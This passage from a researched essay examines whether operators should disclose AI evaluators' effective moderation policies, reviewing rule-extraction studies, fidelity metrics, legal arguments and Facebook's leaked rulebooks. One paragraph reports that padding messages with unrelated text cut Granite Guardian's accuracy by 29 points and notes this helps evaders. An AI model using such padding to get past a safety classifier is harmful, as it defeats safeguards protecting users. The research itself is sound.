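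GloVE matched or beat the older method, GELPE, on every dataset for Granite Guardian, but GELPE had higher fidelity on five of the seven for Llama Guard. Two of those five results mean little, because on OpenAIMod and XSTest GELPE's rules predicted very few of the guard's flags, and most of their agreement with the guard came from items it had let through. This shows in the F1 score, which combines the share of the guard's flags that the rules predict with the share of predicted flags that the guard raised. GELPE scored 0.28 and 0.08 on these two datasets, against 0.67 and 0.66 for GloVE.

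Gajcin and colleagues also tested whether the rules help people. Eighteen IBM employees each saw one of the two rule lists and predicted the guard's verdict on ten XSTest prompts. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those with GELPE's 58%, not a significant difference. No group worked without rules, so the study can't show whether either list helped. Even a reader who applied the rules perfectly would often have been wrong, because the rules have limited fidelity to the guard's verdicts on XSTest. Participants also struggled to understand GloVE's rules. Publishing such a list would not by itself let users predict what will happen to their own messages.

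A rule can also predict verdicts without naming what caused them. CLoVE connects each concept to influential words, but it doesn't remove the concept from the text and rerun the guard. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on reward models. They trained a language model to compare two chatbot answers and name features that might explain why one scored higher. They then rewrote the answers, adding the feature to the lower-scoring one and removing it from the other. A feature passed if adding it raised the score and removing it lowered the score.

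He and colleagues used the features that passed to train the explainer further. Even after this training, only 38% to 48% of the features it named passed both tests, depending on the models involved, although it predicted the reward model's preferences with 82% to 92% accuracy. Some features may have failed because of the rewriting, since it is difficult to add one feature to a text without changing anything else. But the gap matters for disclosure, because if a published rule merely correlates with removals, editing a post to comply with it may make no difference.

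### Learning from past decisions

Outsiders often can't query an evaluator, but they may be able to see what it has removed. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) extracted criteria from moderators' decisions on Reddit, where each community sets its own rules. It used about 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large communities in 2016 and 2017. Earlier researchers had identified these comments by recording comments as users posted them and checking a day later which ones were gone. The same extraction method could work on an AI evaluator's decisions, because it needs only texts and verdicts.

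Kim and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of 97 communities. During training, they split every comment in two at random, had the classifier score each piece separately, and added the scores to predict whether moderators had removed the comment. Because the classifier learned to score fragments, the researchers could give it a phrase on its own and see how strongly that phrase signals removal. Repeating this for thousands of phrases produces a table that compares communities. For example, "Russian" scored 0.96 in the politics community, where users accused each other of being Russian spies, compared with an average of 0.56.

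When the pieces are long, the method is nearly as accurate as an ordinary neural classifier that uses the whole comment, with an F1 score of 0.80 compared with 0.81. When it classified comments using only three-word fragments, which are closer to the entries in the published table, its score fell to 0.69.

The study also shows how little the official rules can reveal. ChatGPT scored 0.70 when it had only the community's name and 0.68 when it also had the rules. According to Kim and colleagues, this is partly because most violations are things like incivility and spam, which ChatGPT already recognises, and partly because nobody can infer the more specific criteria from the wording of the rules. In the fantasy football community, the rules raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48, but the neural classifier trained on past removals reached 0.82. Phrases such as "thinking about starting" strongly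 predicted removal there, probably because the community bans threads about a user's own team, though the data don't record which thread a comment came from.

Phrase tables generally have the weakness that they contain only phrases, so the reader has to guess the rule behind them. In a community about video games, for example, "San Francisco" and "Utah" had unusually high scores. Kim and colleagues interpret this as strict enforcement of the ban on off-topic posts, which is plausible, but the table doesn't include that rule.

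### Recovering principles from preferences

Developers often train and test chatbots on records of which of two answers a person or an AI evaluator preferred. These records don't include reasons. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, tried to recover them. In constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles, the constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers. The inverse problem is to start with the judgments and find the constitution c that best reproduces them:

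maximise agreement(p₀, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

Here p₀ is the set of original choices, and p_M(c) is the set of choices a language model M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the share of choices that match, so it measures fidelity.

The method first asks a language model to suggest principles that could explain individual choices, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each of these principles to all the comparisons, and the method drops principles that rarely apply or are wrong more often than right. The best remaining principles form the constitution.

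An extracted constitution is hard to test because GPT-4o tends to agree with human annotators even without one, so high agreement may reflect the model's own preferences rather than the principles. To control for this, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the annotators' choices in one dataset. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one extracted from 65 other comparisons. The principles clearly carried information about the choices, but left about a third of them unexplained. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

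That last result suggests that a constitution's meaning depends on who applies it. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) examined this directly in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They extracted principles from three datasets with six sets of models and applied each list in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, each principle cast a vote and the majority won. The two procedures agreed on only 73% of comparisons. The language model was right slightly more often (64.5% against 60.7%), probably because it was filling gaps in the list with its own preferences.

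Clifford and colleagues then improved the lists by discarding weak principles early and rewriting borderline ones using cases they got wrong. Agreement between the two procedures rose to 78%, and simple voting became almost as accurate as the language model, at 64.6% against 65.5%. This is encouraging for disclosure, because anyone can check a vote count, whereas a language model's way of weighing principles is itself a hidden policy. But 65% is modest when guessing gives 50%. The datasets record the choices of many people who disagree with each other, so the verdicts of a single AI evaluator may be easier to reconstruct.

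### Writing the rules down first

An operator can give an evaluator detailed rules from the start and publish those, instead of extracting rules from a finished evaluator. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) presents LEDGER, a method for producing such rules automatically.

LEDGER leaves the official policy unchanged in the prompt and adds a "decision playbook" of about ten rules. In the main experiments, a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, first labelled several hundred examples using the official policy alone. A stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, then drafted the rules based on the smaller model's errors. Each rule specifies when it applies and when it does not, and the evaluator must check exceptions before violations within each section of the policy. One exception treats reclaimed slurs and friendly in-group talk as normal speech unless the post expresses hostility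 towards the group. One violation rule covers posts that compare a protected group to animals or filth.

The evaluator has to cite the rule it used for each verdict, so LEDGER can count how many errors each rule fixes and how many correct verdicts it makes wrong. LEDGER locks the rules that do well, has the stronger model revise the others, and deletes any that are never triggered.

Badhe and Tiwari tested LEDGER on two collections of social media posts, HateXplain and Social Bias Frames, and on clauses from consumer contracts. The last column below gives the share of non-hateful posts mentioning certain groups that the evaluator labelled as hate speech or, for contracts, a similar rate for clauses on certain topics.

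| Test | Accuracy, policy alone | Accuracy, with playbook | Subgroup false positives, policy alone → with playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 60.2% | 68.6% | 40.9% → 16.8% |
| Social Bias Frames | 73.1% | 80.0% | 7.4% → 18.5% |
| Consumer contracts | 75.1% | 85.7% | 19.2% → 9.8% |

The average F1 score across categories also rose by 4 to 11 points. The drop in false positives on HateXplain is large and based on 137 posts. The increase on Social Bias Frames, which the paper's abstract omits, is based on only 27 posts. The evaluator wrongly flagged two of them before the playbook and five after, too few to establish that the playbook did harm. But an increase is plausible, because most of the original errors on that dataset were missed hate speech and LEDGER responded by adding violation rules. Its settings also allow some increase in subgroup false positives in exchange for better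 overall performance.

A playbook is written in plain English, so people can see the contestable choices in it and challenge them. The official policy for HateXplain defines hate speech as content that attacks or demeans people because of a protected characteristic. But one learned rule classes stereotyping of demographic or migrant groups as offensive rather than hateful, unless the post incites violence, calls the group subhuman or uses severe slurs. Many people would object to this rule. During training, the evaluator was right on only 30 of the 63 posts for which it cited the rule, but the rule stayed in the playbook because it fixed more errors than it caused.

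But the effective policy can differ from a playbook, as it can from any other prompt. Badhe and Tiwari measured accuracy against human labels but did not measure fidelity, which would require someone else to apply the playbook and compare their verdicts with the evaluator's. The evaluator cited a rule for 88% to almost 100% of test items, but these citations are the model's own reports, and Sadhu and colleagues found that a correct citation doesn't prove that the model applied the rule. Somewhat better evidence is that when Badhe and Tiwari edited or deleted a rule, the verdicts that changed were mainly those for which the evaluator had cited it.

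### What 90% fidelity means

A fidelity of 90% sounds high, but it can be worthless when violations are rare. Kim and colleagues note that moderators normally remove about 5% of Reddit comments. Suppose an AI evaluator does the same and removes 500 of 10,000 comments. Here is how three possible rule lists would compare:

| Rule list | Fidelity | Actual removals it predicts | Predicted removals that happen | Cohen's kappa |
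|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts a removal | 95% | 0 of 500 | None predicted | 0 |
| Wrong on 10% of removed and 10% of kept comments | 90% | 450 of 500 | 450 of 1,400 | 0.43 |
| Misses every removal and predicts 500 others | 90% | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 | −0.05 |

The empty rule list has the highest fidelity, although it contains no information about what the evaluator removes. The second list is useful, but when it predicts that a comment will be removed, it is wrong about two times in three. The third is wrong about every removal and has the same fidelity as the second. An operator that reported only "90% fidelity" could be describing either of them. Separate figures for removed and kept items would distinguish the two lists, as would kappa.

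An extracted policy may also be unable to match the evaluator perfectly. If an evaluator flags the same post in 80% of runs, the best fixed rule will match its verdict on that post only 80% of the time. Repeat runs by Weng and colleagues suggest that some judges give inconsistent verdicts on many items and others on few.

### Rival rules, new items and new models

Two different rule lists can fit the same verdicts equally well. Kim and colleagues found an example in comments about Reddit's moderators. Communities often remove criticism of moderators, and in many of them the word "mod" alone had a high removal score. The rule might be "remove attacks on moderators" or "remove any mention of moderators", and if most past mentions were attacks, both rules would fit the record about equally well. To distinguish between them, the researchers had chatbots write 50 neutral comments containing "mod".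 Of the 60 classifiers they tried, 16 flagged all 50.

This shows that those classifiers had learned the broader rule, but not that the moderators followed it. Kim and colleagues argue that many moderators did, because in 16% of communities moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that mentioned "mod". However, the dataset contains equal numbers of removed and kept comments. With a normal removal rate of 5%, a 90% removal rate in the balanced data corresponds to about 32% on the live site. That is still more than six times the usual rate, but at 32% most comments mentioning "mod" stayed up.

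Findeis and colleagues accept that several constitutions may explain the same data and warn that malicious people could pick the one that suits their prejudices. A company could similarly publish the most flattering of several equally faithful rule lists. Tests like the one with the neutral comments can rule out some candidates, but only if somebody thinks of the right test items.

Fidelity can also fall when the items change. Gajcin and colleagues pasted unrelated text before and after 100 items from OpenAIMod. Granite Guardian's accuracy dropped by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of the extracted rules rose by 4. The researchers count this as a strength of the rules, since irrelevant text didn't affect them, but it made the rules a worse description of the guard. If the rules and the guard were about equally accurate on the original items, as they were on the full dataset, they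 must have disagreed on about a third of the altered texts, compared with 17% of the originals. The rules left out the fact that padding a message changes the guard's verdict, which is particularly useful to know for people who want to evade the guard.

Finally, an extracted policy may not be accurate for a different model. Clifford and colleagues had different language models apply the same principles to the same comparisons. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time, while repeated runs of a single model agreed 81% of the time. Badhe and Tiwari's playbook also gave varying results when they moved it to other models. It reduced subgroup false positives on HateXplain in every case, but the rate was 17% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 26% with GLM-5.2 and 34% with Gemma 4. An operator that replaces its model, as Meta reportedly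 did in switching from Gemini to Muse Spark, would therefore have to repeat the extraction.

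## Why might an evaluator's policy be owed to the people it judges?

People generally expect a government to announce its rules before it punishes anyone for breaking them. The simplest argument for disclosing an evaluator's effective policy extends this expectation to companies. Other arguments start from the right to appeal or from the power of the few firms that run the largest evaluators. All of these arguments face serious objections, and they don't all support disclosing the same thing.

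### Publicity and congruence

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined an inept king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. The two that matter most here are failures of publicity, where Rex keeps his rules from the people who are supposed to follow them, and failures of congruence, where he announces rules and then decides cases differently.

An AI evaluator can lack congruence or publicity even if the company has published its rules. A guard model lacks congruence if it gives the same verdict after someone deletes the rule. A judge that sets its own weights where the rubric gives none lacks publicity, because it applies a rule that nobody announced.

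These failures need different remedies. If the evaluator departs from a clear rule, the operator should fix the evaluator. Publishing the departure would warn people, but they would still be getting verdicts that the rules don't support. If the evaluator has filled a gap in the rules, there is no clear rule to restore, so the operator has to announce the added rule or replace it with another. Fuller's requirements therefore support disclosure most directly when the evaluator has added a rule.

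It is also unclear whether verdicts should match a rule's wording or its purpose. The law journal article *Declaring Law* describes Fuller's last principle as administering rules in a way that fits their purpose. If a policy bans a slur outright and the evaluator leaves up a reclaimed use, it has broken the rule as written but may have served the rule's purpose. *Judge AI* (2026), a study of language models as judges, treats the ability to depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes as a strength of human judges. So a mismatch between text and verdict is not always a wrong. But if the evaluator regularly makes a sensible exception, the operator could announce the exception so that the people it protects know they can speak.

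### "Working law"

American administrative law contains an enforceable duty of this kind. In 1971 the retailer Sears, Roebuck asked the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles unfair labour practices, for internal memoranda. A regional office had relied on one of them when it refused to bring a case for Sears. Sears argued that the memoranda were the only source of the agency's law on some issues. The agency's General Counsel refused to release them, calling some of them mere "guides" for regional staff.

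In *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), reproduced on FindLaw, the Supreme Court found that Congress had a strong aversion to "secret law". It held that memoranda explaining a decision not to bring a case ended the matter for whoever had complained, so they were "final opinions", which agencies generally have to disclose. The agency could withhold memoranda that told staff to bring a case, because the General Counsel would then be a party to the litigation. In a sentence quoted in Tax Notes' *Reply Brief for Appellant* (2021), the Court said that the reasons for an adopted policy, as expressed within the agency, are its "working law".

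An evaluator's operative instructions look a lot like working law, because staff wrote the prompts and chose the thresholds that help determine what happens to each post. The Court judged documents by their effect, although the General Counsel argued that they were only guidance, as an operator might argue about a prompt. By that test, a threshold for automatic removal matters more than one that sends a post to a human reviewer.

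The analogy doesn't extend to the whole effective policy, however, because the doctrine covers only reasons that somebody has already put into a document. It would support publishing a prompt, but not a description of how the model responds to that prompt if nobody has written one.

### Users who can leave

The obvious reply is that a company is not a state. A platform can delete a post or close an account, but it cannot imprison people, and its users can go elsewhere, while most people cannot easily move to another state.

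This difference matters, but private ownership doesn't settle the question. Fuller used "law" broadly enough to include the internal rules of unions, clubs, churches and universities. And the freedom to leave protects people only if they know what they are leaving. A user can compare two platforms' published rules, but not how often each platform's evaluator wrongly flags her dialect as abuse. She may also be judged by the same evaluator after she moves, because several companies sell moderation services to other businesses.

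Another argument rests on what a company tells its users, so it doesn't depend on comparing companies with states. Meta publishes its Community Standards and tells users that everyone is subject to the same rules. A company that makes such statements owes it to its users either to enforce its rules as stated or to correct the statements. This duty is narrower than Fuller's, since a company could escape it by promising less, but it applies however easily users can leave the platform.

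An operator should owe its users more when it is harder for them to leave. A hobby forum run by volunteers owes its members less than a platform where people find customers and keep in touch with relatives. The objection therefore works well against imposing the same duty on every operator, but less well against imposing one on the largest.

### What an appeal needs

If the woman who called her dead cousin "shaheed" appeals the removal of her post, she could argue that the word has several meanings, that she was mourning, or that her cousin had no link to any armed group. Without knowing what the evaluator objected to, she has to guess which argument matters, and the person handling the appeal may have to guess too. Neumann and colleagues argue that moderation needs appeals, deliberation and interpretation of a community's values, none of which a prompt provides by itself.

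*"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on whether different forms of appeal improved people's views of automated moderation decisions. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control. Participants used their appeals to contest the decision, but also to object to automation, the goals of moderation and the system's inconsistency. The study didn't test whether disclosing the evaluator's policy would have helped, but it suggests that adding an appeal form is not enough and that some complaints are about more than the decision on a single post.

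Still, most people who appeal may need only the reason for the decision in their own case. The regional office's letter to Sears, for example, said that Sears had withdrawn too late from a group of employers that bargained jointly. Sears appealed and won without ever seeing the memoranda it was suing for. Telling the woman "we read this word as praise for a terrorist" would likewise give her something specific to dispute, and would be far more useful to her than a list of 50 extracted rules.

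But that letter described a judgment people had made and written down, whereas a language model's stated reason may have little to do with its verdict. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) found that models can appear accurate while misapplying or inventing legal norms. Keydar and colleagues write that the "reasoning" of such models gives only an impression of explainability. If the woman successfully disputes an invented reason, the real cause of the removal will still apply when she posts again.

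An operator can check the reason given for a verdict by changing the post and running the evaluator again. If replacing "shaheed" with "late" reverses the verdict, the word probably mattered. For an individual appeal, this test is better evidence than an extracted policy, because a policy that is accurate overall can still be wrong about the post in dispute.

Someone who complains of unequal treatment needs evidence about many decisions, because the reason for a single removal can't show her that the evaluator flags her dialect more often than others. Facebook resisted this kind of scrutiny in one of the Oversight Board's earliest cases. According to Keydar and colleagues, the company said it was irrelevant whether an automated process had removed the post, and it wanted the Board to focus on the outcome, not the method. But restoring one post doesn't change the evaluator, which may keep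 removing similar posts. The right to appeal therefore supports disclosing tested reasons to individuals and evidence about patterns to people who challenge the system.

### Hidden choices by a few firms

Some evaluators don't judge people. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and the chatbot has no claim to be told the rules. But those scores affect what millions of users can find out. The case for disclosure here is that a few firms have the power to make value choices that influence a great deal of speech and AI behaviour, and nobody else can examine those choices.

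Cofone and Strandburg (2026) make a version of this argument in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but can serve its own interests instead, because the principal can't easily check. They argue that both public and private decision-makers are, to varying degrees, agents of the public. Secrecy can help an agent hide poor or self-serving decisions, so Cofone and Strandburg think regulators should not take an agent's reasons for secrecy at face value.

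The most debatable step is calling a company an agent of the public. That description is easy to accept for a city that assigns children to schools by algorithm, but harder for a private forum, whose owners never agreed to act for anyone else. The phrase "to varying degrees" leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

Their practical test is easier to accept than the theory behind it. They would start with error rates, which a company can disclose without revealing how its system works. Large differences between groups, or many more errors in one direction than the other, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the company could rebut. Under this test, the commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues audited would have to explain their error rates. Perspective, for example, missed most of the hateful statements in one collection but wrongly flagged very few acceptable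 ones. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the threshold the researchers used.

Publishing these choices may not be enough to make them legitimate. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that the political community, rather than the firms that build AI systems, should write the consequential rules for those systems. Under its "public constitutional AI", a model would have to follow rules that the public adopts through open procedures and can amend, and the reasons for those rules would be published. The public would still need some way to check that the model follows the rules, so Fuller's requirement of congruence would still apply.

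Some evidence suggests that people care who makes moderation decisions. Stanford HAI's *Algorithms and the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation* (2022) describes a survey that showed US Facebook users moderation decisions and randomly varied who had supposedly made them. Participants considered algorithms the most impartial decision-makers but saw panels of experts as more legitimate. The survey measured perceptions, which can't establish a duty, and it predates the large-scale use of language models as moderators. Still, it suggests that treating everyone alike isn't enough to make users accept an evaluator.

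### Editorial freedom and trade secrets

A newspaper editor doesn't have to publish her criteria for choosing which letters to print. Platforms can argue that they too make editorial choices, and that a government that forces them to explain those choices could use the explanations to pressure them. In the United States, this argument also has constitutional force.

The objection that disclosure burdens editorial freedom is most persuasive when it concerns choices that somebody made. Suppose a classifier flags factual statements about a minority because of a quirk in its training data, and nobody at the company knows. Publishing that pattern would not expose an editor's judgment, because no editor chose it. The company could answer that it chose to delegate the decision to a model. But it could disclose how the model behaves and still keep using it, so the burden on its editorial freedom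 would come mainly from public criticism and whatever officials did with the information.

The economic argument for trade secrecy is that companies would have less reason to develop an expensive evaluator if rivals could copy it. Cofone and Strandburg accept this argument in some commercial settings but think companies overuse it. Secrecy benefits society only where innovators couldn't otherwise recover their investment, and many can do so through contracts, patents or the advantage of being first. The law also normally allows competitors to work out a secret by studying the product. They may be unable to study a decision system that a company uses only internally, so its secret could last indefinitely.

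The strength of the trade-secret claim depends on what the company would have to reveal. Learning that an evaluator is harsher on one dialect is of little use to a rival, but a good prompt can be valuable. Badhe and Tiwari's short playbook made a small model clearly more accurate, and a competitor could copy it quickly. If anyone can query a service, outsiders can already discover part of its effective policy, as the commercial audit showed. Trade secrecy is therefore a better reason to withhold some operative instructions than to withhold a description of the verdicts. Companies also warn that disclosure would make gaming easier, which is a separate problem.

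### Policies that nobody knows

All these arguments are simpler when the operator already knows the evaluator's policy. It is less obvious that an operator could owe people a policy it has never worked out.

The Sears decision points against such a duty. The Supreme Court reversed the part of a lower court's order that required the agency to produce explanations where a memorandum referred only to "the circumstances of the case". The statute required agencies to release certain documents they had already written, but it didn't require them to write new ones or give the public a right to intelligible opinions in all cases. However, the Court was interpreting one statute, and other official bodies have asked for more. *Affirmatively Disclosing Agency Legal Materials* (Bell, Coglianese and colleagues, 2023) quotes a 1971 recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States, which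 advises federal agencies on procedure. The recommendation was that policies affecting the public "should be articulated and made known" as far as feasible, which can mean writing down a policy for the first time.

There are two good reasons to expect a large operator to investigate its evaluator. First, if operators had to disclose only what they already knew, a company could avoid publishing embarrassing findings by never looking for them. Second, the operator chose to hand the decisions to a system it doesn't fully understand. Society often expects those who create a risk to investigate it. A drug company, for example, can't avoid responsibility for side effects by declining to run trials.

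A duty to publish the complete effective policy would be unreasonable, though, because nobody can currently do it. One of Rex's eight failures was to demand things people could not do, and a disclosure law could make the same mistake. A duty to make reasonable efforts is more plausible. Cofone and Strandburg argue that useful disclosures are possible even for systems whose inner workings nobody can interpret. What is reasonable would depend on the number of people affected, the seriousness of the consequences and the cost of the tests. Volunteers who moderate with a borrowed prompt could not afford to run extraction on every major version of an evaluator, as Meta could.

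### When an extract misleads

Some scholars doubt that transparency achieves what its supporters hope for. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford list ten limitations of the transparency ideal, several of which apply directly to extracted policies. People can see part of a system without understanding it. A disclosure can soon be out of date because the system changes. It may also achieve nothing if the people who receive the information have no power to act on it. Ananny and Crawford conclude that accountability requires examining the people, institutions and code around an algorithm as well as the algorithm itself.

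An extracted rule list can also do harm. Suppose again that the evaluator removes 500 of 10,000 comments, and that the list is wrong about 10% of the removed comments and 10% of the kept ones. Users who followed the list would hold back 950 comments that the evaluator would have left up, and would still lose 50 that were safe according to the list. The 950 could include a lot of legitimate speech. A user might reasonably feel worse treated after relying on the company's own list than if the company had published nothing.

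But if the effective policy isn't disclosed, users still have the published rules, which can also be a poor guide to removals, as Kim and colleagues found on Reddit. The extract should therefore be compared with those rules. Both are imperfect descriptions, but the extract may well be the better one.

Publishing an extracted policy is worse than publishing nothing when the company presents it as the rules themselves, omits its error rate, or picks the most flattering of several lists of rules that fit the evaluator's verdicts equally well. Ordinary users would have little chance of noticing any of this. *Transparent to whom* argues that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a "critical audience". For an extracted policy, that audience would have to include people with the skill and access to run new items through the evaluator and check whether the published rules predict its verdicts.

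## What happened when platforms' internal moderation rules became public?

The nearest precedent for disclosing an AI evaluator's policy is the publication of the rulebooks that platforms wrote for human moderators. Some of these rulebooks leaked, and companies chose to release others. They described what moderators were supposed to do, which may differ from what moderators did. Still, their publication shows how people use detailed rules once they have them, and how companies respond.

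### The 2017 leak

When Facebook, now Meta, started in 2004, it had no clear policy on what users could post. According to Keydar and colleagues, it formed a team to write one in 2009. For years afterward, it published fairly general Community Standards and gave its moderators a much more detailed version that outsiders could not see.

In May 2017 the Guardian published parts of the detailed version of Facebook's moderation rules. The Irish Times' reprint, *Facebook’s secret rulebook on sex, terrorism and violence*, describes more than 100 manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts. Moderators had to delete "Someone shoot Trump" because heads of state were a protected category, but could leave up "fuck off and die" because the guidelines did not treat it as a credible threat. Users could post handmade art that showed sexual activity, but not digital art that did. Photos of non-sexual child abuse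 could stay up unless the person sharing them was celebrating the abuse.

That last rule sounds appalling in a list, but the reason given in the slides was that someone might recognise the child and help. People who saw only the rule would probably judge it more harshly than people who also saw the reason. An extracted policy would have the same problem, because extraction recovers rules but not the reasons for them.

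The leak caused a lot of controversy, mostly over the threats Facebook tolerated. An academic commentary in The Conversation called the rules arbitrary in places, but found this unsurprising because platforms were so new and governments had offered them so little guidance. Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy, thanked the Guardian for showing how hard it was to decide what to allow. She also said the company kept some of its methods private to discourage "workarounds" (Fortune, 2017).

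Critics had already forced Facebook to change a rule without seeing its rulebook. In 2016 the company removed a famous Vietnam War photograph because the girl in it was naked. It reversed the decision after an outcry, and the leaked files contained a new exception for newsworthy nudity. The critics succeeded because the removal was public and obviously wrong, but most wrongful removals attract no such attention.

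### The 2018 release

Facebook published its internal guidelines on 24 April 2018. The new text ran to 27 pages (Lev-Ram, 2018, *Facebook Tries to Bring More Transparency to Opaque Set of Guidelines*) and nearly 8,000 words (*Here’s What Facebook Won’t Let You Post*). The rules were specific. For example, a ban on celebrating violence now came with a list of captions that would break it, including remarks expressing enjoyment of someone's suffering or humiliation.

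In the announcement, Bickert said that publishing the guidelines would help people understand where Facebook drew the line on "nuanced issues", and that providing the details would make it easier for everyone, including experts, to suggest improvements. She said the rules were not new. When asked whether the company had taken anything out, she said the public standards "closely mirror our internal guidelines".

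Facebook also began letting users appeal the removal of individual posts that day, if the posts had been removed for nudity or sexual activity, hate speech or graphic violence. A person would review the decision, typically within 24 hours. Previously, users could appeal only if the company removed a whole profile, page or group. Detailed public rules make it easier to argue an appeal, but Facebook could have introduced these appeals without publishing its rules.

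CJR's *Facebook pulls back the curtain on what kinds of speech it tolerates* (2018) said that Facebook "finally gave in to pressure from critics" when it published its guidelines. The Guardian's leak was part of that pressure, but the leak had come 11 months earlier, and by the time of publication Facebook was also being criticized over fake accounts, Russian trolls and false information. There is no way to tell whether Facebook would have published the guidelines without the leak.

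Some critics wanted a different kind of disclosure. Malkia Cyril, an activist who had pressed Facebook to make its moderation less racially biased, called the release "just a drop in the bucket" and asked for an independent audit. She could read the published rules to see whether a rule was biased, but not whether moderators applied a neutral rule more harshly to Black users.

### What Facebook kept back

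Eight months later, an employee who thought the company had too much power gave the New York Times more than 1,400 pages of rules. The guidelines on hate speech alone ran to 200 pages, according to New Straits Times' *Facebook's secret rule book for global political speech* (2019), a reprint of the resulting article. Much of the leaked material was slides, so comparing 1,400 pages with the 27 that Facebook had published exaggerates the gap. But the leak also included an unpublished spreadsheet of every person and group that Facebook had quietly banned as a hate figure.

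The files contained mistakes. Facebook had once told moderators to remove appeals for the victims of an Indonesian volcano because a co-sponsor was on its list of banned groups. Another slide told them that any post degrading an entire religion broke Indian law. According to an extract in the Berkman Klein Center's *Inside Facebook’s Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech* (2018), the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun pointed out that Indian law prohibits blasphemy only in certain conditions, such as when the speaker intends to inflame violence. Bickert had said she wanted this kind of expert feedback, but Arun could give it only because somebody had leaked the slide.

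Facebook (2018) replied that its policies were "public, not 'secret'". It had started publishing minutes of its policy meetings and planned to add a log of changes to the standards. It also disputed the claim that a paperwork error had let an extremist group stay on the platform in Myanmar, saying it had banned the group in April 2018 and immediately begun removing support for it. But it admitted that "one outdated training deck" had still been in circulation. This somewhat undercuts the reply, because it shows that a platform can publish a correct rule while some of its moderators learn an older one.

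Publishing the rules made later changes visible. When Meta loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025, Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, could list what the company had deleted and added. One addition allowed users to allege that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. Schneider works on Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to the terms and policies of online services.

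Two days after the change, The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) described training materials that showed moderators how to apply the new rules. Meta promised in its public standards to protect immigrants from "the most severe attacks", but the materials marked "Mexican immigrants are trash!" as allowed. They also drew a distinction that few readers of the public standards would have predicted, allowing "Migrants are no better than vomit" but banning "Muslims make me want to throw up" on the grounds that the second sentence accuses a group of causing sickness.

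After the article appeared, a Meta spokesman said one of the examples was wrong. The materials had marked a slur against a transgender 17-year-old as allowed, but Meta had meant it as an example of what to remove. The exposure led Meta to correct the error the same day. An error like this can be worse than a mistake in the public standards, because moderators learn from the examples.

### The exception that Facebook lost

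Facebook banned praise and support for anyone on its list of dangerous individuals and organisations. In January 2021 an American Instagram user posted a picture of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, imprisoned in Turkey since 1999. The caption invited people to discuss his solitary confinement. An automated system flagged the post, a moderator removed it as support for Öcalan, and a second moderator agreed. The user appealed to the Oversight Board.

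While preparing its case, Facebook found guidance it had written in 2017, partly out of concern about Öcalan's imprisonment, that allowed this kind of discussion. The Oversight Board's *Öcalan’s isolation* recounts that the company had failed to transfer the guidance to a new review system in 2018. Moderators had then enforced the ban without the exception for about three years, and nobody had noticed. Facebook restored the post but said it could not work out how many others it had wrongly removed.

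The Board concluded that public rules "empower" users to point out the company's mistakes. If the exception had been public, the user in this case might have cited it in the first appeal. That might not have restored the post, since the exception was missing from the moderators' standard guidance. But if users had kept citing a rule that moderators could not find, Facebook would probably have discovered the problem in less than three years.

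The Board also asked Facebook to check whether its classifiers had learned from the wrongful removals. The company declined in Meta's *Case regarding the support of Abdullah Ӧcalan, founder of the PKK*. It said that its automated systems learn from reviewers' answers to a fixed set of questions, and that losing the guidance had not affected them because it was not part of those questions.

This explanation is hard to accept because a reviewer who does not know about an exception may well answer the questions differently, and Meta says those answers help train the classifiers. If reviewers did so, the classifiers learned to flag posts that the company's rules allowed, and giving the guidance back to human reviewers would not have undone that.

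Meta agreed to restore the guidance and to say in its public standards that users may discuss human rights abuses against people on the list. These changes resulted from the appeal, because the company had not known about the problem until then.

### The list of dangerous organisations

The list itself leaked in October 2021. The Intercept's *Revealed* published a nearly complete copy with over 4,000 people and groups, along with the instructions that told moderators how to use it. The instructions sorted the entries into three tiers:

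| Tier | Who is in it | What other users may say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alleged terrorist, hate and criminal groups and their members | No praise or support, even for nonviolent activities |
| 2 | Armed groups that mainly attack governments rather than civilians | Praise for nonviolent actions, but no "substantive support" |
| 3 | Groups that repeatedly use hate speech or seem close to violence, including many American militias | Anything the other rules allow |

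Facebook had refused to publish the list, saying this would endanger employees, create legal risks and help banned groups get around the rules. It gave The Intercept no information about any specific threat to its staff. Users could lose a post or an account for praising someone on the list, but because it was secret, they could not check beforehand who was on it.

Once Facebook's list was public, people could criticise specific entries and omissions. Facebook gave a US government sanctions list as the source for nearly 1,000 of the terrorism entries, and the top tier included the Iran Tractor Manufacturing Company. Experts who reviewed the list for The Intercept said it treated Muslim groups much more harshly than white militias. Facebook answered that it sorted groups by their behaviour and had more than 250 white supremacist organisations in its highest tiers. In India, The Wire objected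 that the list left out Hindu nationalist groups. Just Security argued that Facebook should admit that it decided for itself whom to list.

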